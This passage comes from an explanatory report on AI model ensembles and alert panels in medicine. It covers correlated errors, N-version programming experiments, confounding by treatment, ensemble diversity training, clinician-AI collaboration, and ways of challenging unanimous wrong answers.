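*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) also found a gain among small models on medical questions. Its best single model averaged 77.7% and its best voting combination 78.9%. Other combinations scored as low as 72.2%, so the gain depended on choosing the right members. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best five-model vote scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of about nine right answers out of 359. One of the five was a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B, which suggests that a weak member can occasionally contribute useful votes. But the researchers found this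 combination by searching on the same questions used to score it, and they describe the gain as an upper limit.

Task format should also matter, because wrong votes can split among several options on an exam question but not among alerts that miss a patient. Split votes may explain how the unaided radiology panel beat its best member even though many of its models were weak.

There is little direct evidence on how question format affects voting. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025) combined three leading models' answers to Romanian biology questions by vote. The vote beat the best member on "group-choice" questions (53.4% against 52.4%) but lost on single-choice (71.9% against 73.3%) and multiple-choice questions (56.0% against 58.5%). These differences are too small to show much. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that hiding the answer options cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, but they tested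 voting only with the options visible. Doctors usually have no list of options when they see a new patient, so results from votes on exams may not apply to clinical practice.

Panels have more to gain when their answers can be checked. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* had its models review one another's reasoning, and this consistently did better than only counting votes. A reviewer can reject a popular answer if the argument for it is bad. Review helps most when a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce, as with a computer program that can be tested. It helps less when the reviewer shares the mistaken belief behind an answer, and models tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

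A deterioration alert offers little to review because it gives a risk score without an argument. Another model could read the chart and look for signs not reflected in the score, but it could not confirm that the patient was about to deteriorate.

### Answers already on file

All of these tests scored systems against answers that researchers already had. For exam questions, those answers came from a key, which no treatment can change. Bedi and colleagues used real patients, but all of them had already received one of four diagnoses, so the test excluded people who had abdominal pain but no serious illness. Sharma and colleagues came closest to using clinical outcomes, but part of their reference was the treatment that had resolved each patient's problem, which cannot show how the patient would have fared under a different plan.

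Treatment had also confounded the records of deaths in intensive care. No doctor acted on the systems' predictions in any of these tests, so the systems could not change the outcomes used to score them. The results therefore do not show how a panel performs once doctors start treating patients because of the panel's warnings.

This gap affects even the choice of the best member. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment. A hospital acts on its best alert, which catches 90 of them, and runs another in the background that independently catches 80. If treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among the patients the best alert flags, 55 remain in the records. The best alert flagged 45 of these (82%) and the background alert 44 (80%), so the best alert's lead shrinks from ten points to two. If treatment prevents three-quarters, the best alert seems to catch only 69% and the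 background alert still 80%, so a hospital that relied on these records would switch to the worse alert.

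## Choosing systems that fail differently and acting on their disagreement

Most of the panels that failed to beat their best member consisted of language models trained on much the same text and given the same question. A hospital could instead choose members that fail on different patients. Buying from separate companies is not enough to ensure this, as software engineers learned in the 1980s.

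### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. This method, N-version programming, assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption.

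Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted version's.

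Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two cases, eight programs failed together. A shared university doesn't explain these joint failures, because the common faults in the preliminary analysis all affected programs from both universities.

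Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Two programs with this mistake used different algorithms, so one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification.

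They also warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that voting was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. The two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least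 once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same cases, as did 55% of those from different agents.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual programs' failures. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but nearly a third of the groups still failed because of a shared error, on average about 416 times each and never more than 419.

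Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers work out what could make all the copies fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. A hospital can do the same with the causes of shared error among its AI systems.

### What each kind of difference removes

| What differs | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
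| Vendor | Mistakes in one company's code, settings or base model | Whatever both companies learned from hospital records |
| Architecture | Limits of one method, such as ignoring slow trends | Errors in the training outcome, late or missing inputs |
| Training population | Local habits of treating, testing and billing | Habits that most hospitals share |
| Outcome definition | Errors from one stand-in, such as cost for illness | Late or missing inputs, flaws in the new definition |
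| Type of input | Late or missing chart entries | A confounded outcome, if the new system also trains on it |
| Mechanistic rule | Patterns that treatment created in the records | Bad inputs, and whatever the rule's authors overlooked |
| Human | Errors from data that the human doesn't rely on | Patients whom nobody suspects |

A new vendor doesn't fix a confounded outcome. In the earlier example, 60% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would deteriorate if untreated and 30% if treated. If hospitals already treat 90% of these patients, only 33% deteriorate in the records. Every vendor that trains on such records will learn a risk of about 33%, and a better vendor with more data will only get closer to that figure. An alert that sounds above 40% will therefore stay silent, even though the risk without treatment is 60%.

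Training an alert on a different population helps if doctors there treat patients differently. In hospitals that treated only 30% of these patients, 51% would deteriorate, and an alert trained there would sound for them. A vendor could also change the outcome that the alert is trained to predict, for example by counting emergency treatment as well as collapse. That outcome would include patients whose treatment prevented a collapse, but also everyone whom doctors treated unnecessarily.

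A mechanistic rule is based on knowledge of how the body works. A rule that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have protected the asthmatics in the 1990s pneumonia project, because it doesn't depend on which patients in the records survived. But a rule about kidney function that relies on creatinine will be as late as any other alert that relies on it.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers, mostly of similar accuracy, with one standard model. Their errors were most like the standard model's when only the random starting point of training differed. The errors became less alike when the difference was in the training settings, architecture, training objective or training data, in that order. The standard model was right on 76.5% of images. Averaging its predictions with those of a model that was right on 75.5%,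 and differed in both objective and data, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

This is decent evidence that new data matter more than a new architecture. The finding may not carry over fully to hospital records, because the outcomes in them can depend on how patients were treated, unlike the labels on photographs.

The evidence for relying on a change of vendor is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When the two companies' models chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is too small to show that they chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, but the results give a hospital no reason to treat agreement between vendors' models as proof that an answer is right.

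### When a weaker member improves a panel

A system that fails differently may also fail more often. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for yes-or-no questions with both answers equally likely, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate systems if their errors are independent. Overlapping errors are therefore the only reason in that setting to choose a less accurate system. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, choosing models by how much new information each added did better than choosing the most accurate ones.

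In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) works out when a weaker second system helps. Suppose the hospital's best alert catches 90 of 100 deteriorating patients and a second alert, whose errors are independent of the first's, catches 80. The second alert catches 8 of the 10 patients the first one misses (the possible rescues) and misses 18 patients the first one catches (the possible damage). The possible damage always exceeds the possible rescues by the difference in accuracy, here 10 patients.

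Whether the pair beats the better alert depends on how well the combination decides between them. Let r be the share of cases that the second system could rescue, Δ the accuracy gap, α the share of possible rescues that succeed and γ the share of possible damage that occurs. If the combination rarely changes cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong, it helps when

α/γ > 1 + Δ/r

Combining the two alerts beats using the first alone only if α is more than 2.25 times γ. If the combination keeps 6 of the 8 patients that only the second alert catches and loses 3 of the 18 that only the first catches, it catches 93 in total. If the second alert still caught 80 patients but only 2 of the 10 that the first misses, α would have to be more than six times γ, and even a perfect combination would catch only 92.

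Ali tested this on ten open-weight models that answered science questions and investigated simulated computer crimes. The ordinary error correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a pair gained. A formula that also used the accuracy gap ranked the pairs much better, with rank correlations of 0.84 on the data used to fit it and 0.51 and 0.84 on two other tests. Low error correlation alone is therefore a poor reason to buy a second system.

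How much a weak model helps depends on which model it is combined with. In image experiments by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, adding a model with 75.5% accuracy to one with 80.9% raised accuracy to 84.9%, but adding the same model to one with 82.9% raised it to only 83.2%.

How much a different alert helps the hospital also depends on the rule for acting on alerts. The hospital's three current alerts all miss the same ten patients. The table shows the results of replacing the third with an alert whose misses are independent of the other two. All the alerts have the same false-alarm rate as before.

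| Third alert | Patients a majority vote misses | Patients for whom no alert sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Present one, misses 20 including the shared ten | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Different, misses 20 | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Different, misses 30 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Different, misses 50 | 20.0 | 5.6 |

Under a majority vote, every replacement makes the panel worse, even the one as accurate as the alert it replaces. The two remaining alerts still outvote it on all ten shared misses. But if a single alarm is enough for staff to check the patient, even a replacement that misses half of all deteriorating patients cuts the number who get no warning from about ten to between five and six.

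A panel can instead learn how much weight to give each member. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a model with poor predictions could still be informative if its biases differed enough from the others'. But learning these weights requires known outcomes, and the hospital's records are weakest on outcomes.

### Training systems to err differently

Developers can also build the difference in. Negative correlation learning trains several models together and rewards each one for departing from the group's average. If qᵢ is one model's score, q̄ the average score and y the recorded outcome, each model tries to minimise

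(qᵢ − y)² − λ(qᵢ − q̄)²

Each model trains alone when λ is 0, but when λ is 1, the average of these losses equals the squared error of the panel's mean score, so only the panel's accuracy counts. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) extends the method to other measures of error and lets developers choose any point between the two extremes.

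Training models to differ reduces their individual accuracy. Suppose the right score for a patient is 0.6. If three models all say 0.55, their average squared error is 0.0025, and so is the squared error of the panel's average. If they say 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average squared error is 0.027, but the panel's average is exactly right. Full joint training rewards the second group. If the first model in that group then goes offline, the other two average 0.7 instead of 0.6.

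Joint training can also fail outright. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) attributes the failure to models learning artificial differences that cancel out on the training data but not on new cases.

Neither version fixes a confounded outcome. If the records imply a 33% risk for a patient whose untreated risk is 60%, the training spreads the models' predictions around 33%, so they disagree more but their average is still wrong. One developer also has to train all the models together, so the hospital gives up any protection it had from using separate companies.

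### Showing the disagreement to a doctor

Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) think it is a mistake to combine models' answers into one. In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, they propose a framework that runs many models in parallel and shows clinicians where the models differ. They regard a model's bias as a possible specialisation, provided its origin is documented, and its hallucinations (invented claims) as provisional hypotheses for a clinician to check. They think a single confident answer encourages doctors to trust it too much, and that seeing models disagree makes doctors think.

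In a demonstration, Abtahi and colleagues gave 12 synthetic cases to more than 30 language models and sorted each diagnosis by the share of models that proposed it. A diagnosis was primary if at least 30% of models proposed it, an alternative if 10% to 29% did, and a minority view if less than 10% did. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%. The researchers used no patient data, did not measure accuracy or safety, and say the demonstration is not a validated clinical tool.

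Some of the paper's results count against its premise. European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, less often than American models did (2.0 mentions per model versus 5.6), so a model's origin was a poor guide to its knowledge. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi describes a regional model that flagged a genetic condition all the others had missed. This account matches a hypothetical four-model scenario in the paper better than it matches the measured results, in which 63% of the models agreed on the Mediterranean fever case.

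An obvious objection to acting on disagreement is the workload. One case of kidney disease produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some of them implausible. If a hospital ran 30 alerts that each sounded independently for 10% of healthy patients, 96% of healthy patients would trigger at least one. Even the three-alert hospital has about 270 split votes a month, and only 27 of those patients would deteriorate.

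Sivaraman and colleagues found some evidence that having to choose among several suggested treatments burdens doctors. Critical care physicians who saw two or three suggestions chose an optimal treatment in 47.9% of decisions, about the same as those with no advice (47.1%). Those who saw a single recommendation did so in 56.3%, though neither difference was statistically significant. A few physicians who saw several options complained of frustration or confusion when the options conflicted. All the options came from one system, so the study did not directly test a panel.

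Passing the decision to a doctor can also make a patient's treatment depend on which doctor she gets, whereas a vote among the systems selects the same treatment for identical patients. Without advice, the physicians in that experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case.

To limit the doctor's workload, Abtahi and colleagues propose showing only the consensus and an indicator of uncertainty by default, and adding the full range of model outputs when the models disagree enough. Their stated goal is to make the range visible only when it matters. This is sensible interface design, but models that share an error agree with each other, so the doctor would see only the default display.

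The demonstration may contain examples of shared errors. In the case labelled Wilson's disease, a harmful build-up of copper, the listed primary diagnosis was post-traumatic stress disorder, with 90% consensus. If the label is the right answer, nearly every model made the same mistake. The paper's table gives diagnostic codes for both conditions, so it is unclear which was intended, but the paper describes the result only as "strong consensus achieved".

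### Clinicians and models on the same cases

A clinician differs from a language model in more ways than another model does. She can examine the patient, and she didn't learn medicine by predicting text. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested whether clinicians and models therefore make different errors. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models on 2,133 written cases. They scored each diagnosis by its rank on each list and gave more weight to lists from more accurate sources.

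Groups that mixed physicians and models made better diagnoses than individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only one kind. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did.

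The physicians' and models' errors were still not independent, because some cases were hard for both. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but noticeably less often in the cases that a model had missed.

The five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old, and newer ones may make fewer errors for physicians to correct. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. As in the exam-style tests of machine-only panels, treatment could not change the correct answers.

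Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this overlap itself before adopting a model. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis and plan. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and sorts the cases into four groups. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the counts are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
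|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Independent errors would coincide in about 7 cases, so 15 is 2.1 times the expected number. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. With 20,000 cases it would pass 60% of the time, but the example hospital would need 20 months to collect that many.

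The four counts are useful, but a limit of 1.2 seems much too strict. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and the error correlation is only about 0.10. The physicians and models that Zöller and colleagues studied would also exceed the limit, with ratios of roughly 1.3 to 1.4, even though combining them improved the diagnoses. A hospital would do better to ask how many clinician errors the model could catch and how many new ones it could introduce. The audit also needs a trusted reference outcome, so it suits diagnoses better than deterioration alerts.

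Measured overlap can also change once people start working with the model. Suppose a clinician and a model each miss 20 of 100 patients independently, so on average they miss 4 of the same patients. If the clinician starts copying the model's answer in a random half of cases, she still misses 20 patients on average, but the model now misses 12 of those too. Testing her accuracy and the model's separately would not detect this increase in shared errors.

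There is good evidence that this happens in both directions. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training about AI. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

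Clinicians should therefore record a judgement before they see the model's, and theirs should not be an input to the model. This is practical for a diagnosis but much harder for a deterioration alert, because nobody writes down a forecast for every patient every 15 minutes. The danger with alerts is that staff watch patients less closely when no alert sounds. If nurses would have spotted five of the ten patients whom all the alerts miss, but spot only two because they rely on the alerts, three more patients go unnoticed.

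### Acting on splits and testing unanimity

The simplest rule is to ask someone else when the first two judgements differ. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second human only if the first disagrees with a group of models or has low confidence. Amoei and colleagues would also send such cases to an independent second clinician, because always deferring to one side would destroy the independence that the audit measured.

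In their example, 140 of the 1,000 cases would go to a second clinician. If she is right about 80% of them, 28 errors remain among the split cases, plus the 15 shared errors that nobody questioned. The total would be 43 errors, compared with 95 for the first clinician alone. This is a large improvement for 140 second opinions, but more than a third of the remaining errors are now shared.

A system can also abstain, giving no answer when it is unsure. Early systems built from paired programs did this when the programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that turned the signals red, and a wing-flap controller on the Airbus A310 that disconnected itself because the crew had backup procedures. Hospitals have no equivalent safe default, because an untreated patient may get worse while she waits. Abstaining there is useful only if a clinician is free to take over.

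Neither rule has any effect when every member gives the same wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens and tried to detect it. Their panel was eight answers from one small model (8 billion parameters), so the study is weak evidence of how often different systems share errors, but it is still a useful test of what can be done when all the answers agree.

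On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). The error rate for unanimous answers was 17.7% and 22.3% on two other medical tests, and 79.0% on the hardest test.

Wang and colleagues then challenged each unanimous answer:

1. The model writes search queries for evidence against its own answer.
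2. A search system retrieves medical documents that match those queries.
3. The model answers eight more times with the documents in view and an instruction to consider the opposing case.
4. If the majority no longer supports the original answer, that answer is suspect.

Across the three main tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The evidence itself seems to have caused the changes. Without documents, the instruction to consider the opposing case changed none of the 746 MedQA answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

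At those rates, the challenge would flag 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers and about 21 to 36 of the 646 correct ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to call a doctor. But at least 73 of the 100 errors would go unflagged, so an answer that stays the same is only slightly more trustworthy than before. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, changed 54.2% of its wrong answers, but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

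Wang and colleagues also used the challenge to decide when the system should abstain. They combined its result with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a cutoff using questions with known answers. With a permitted error rate of 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. Only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with, so the 15% limit is easier to meet than it sounds. With more questions for setting the cutoff, the researchers could lower the limit to 10%, but the system then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

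The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, and the hospital needs trusted answers for those.

For deterioration alerts, the closest equivalent to counter-evidence is a new measurement, such as vital signs or a blood test, for patients who trigger no alert. If a test could identify half of the ten patients whom all the alerts miss, the hospital would have to test all 666 patients without an alert to find five of them, or about 133 patients for each one found.
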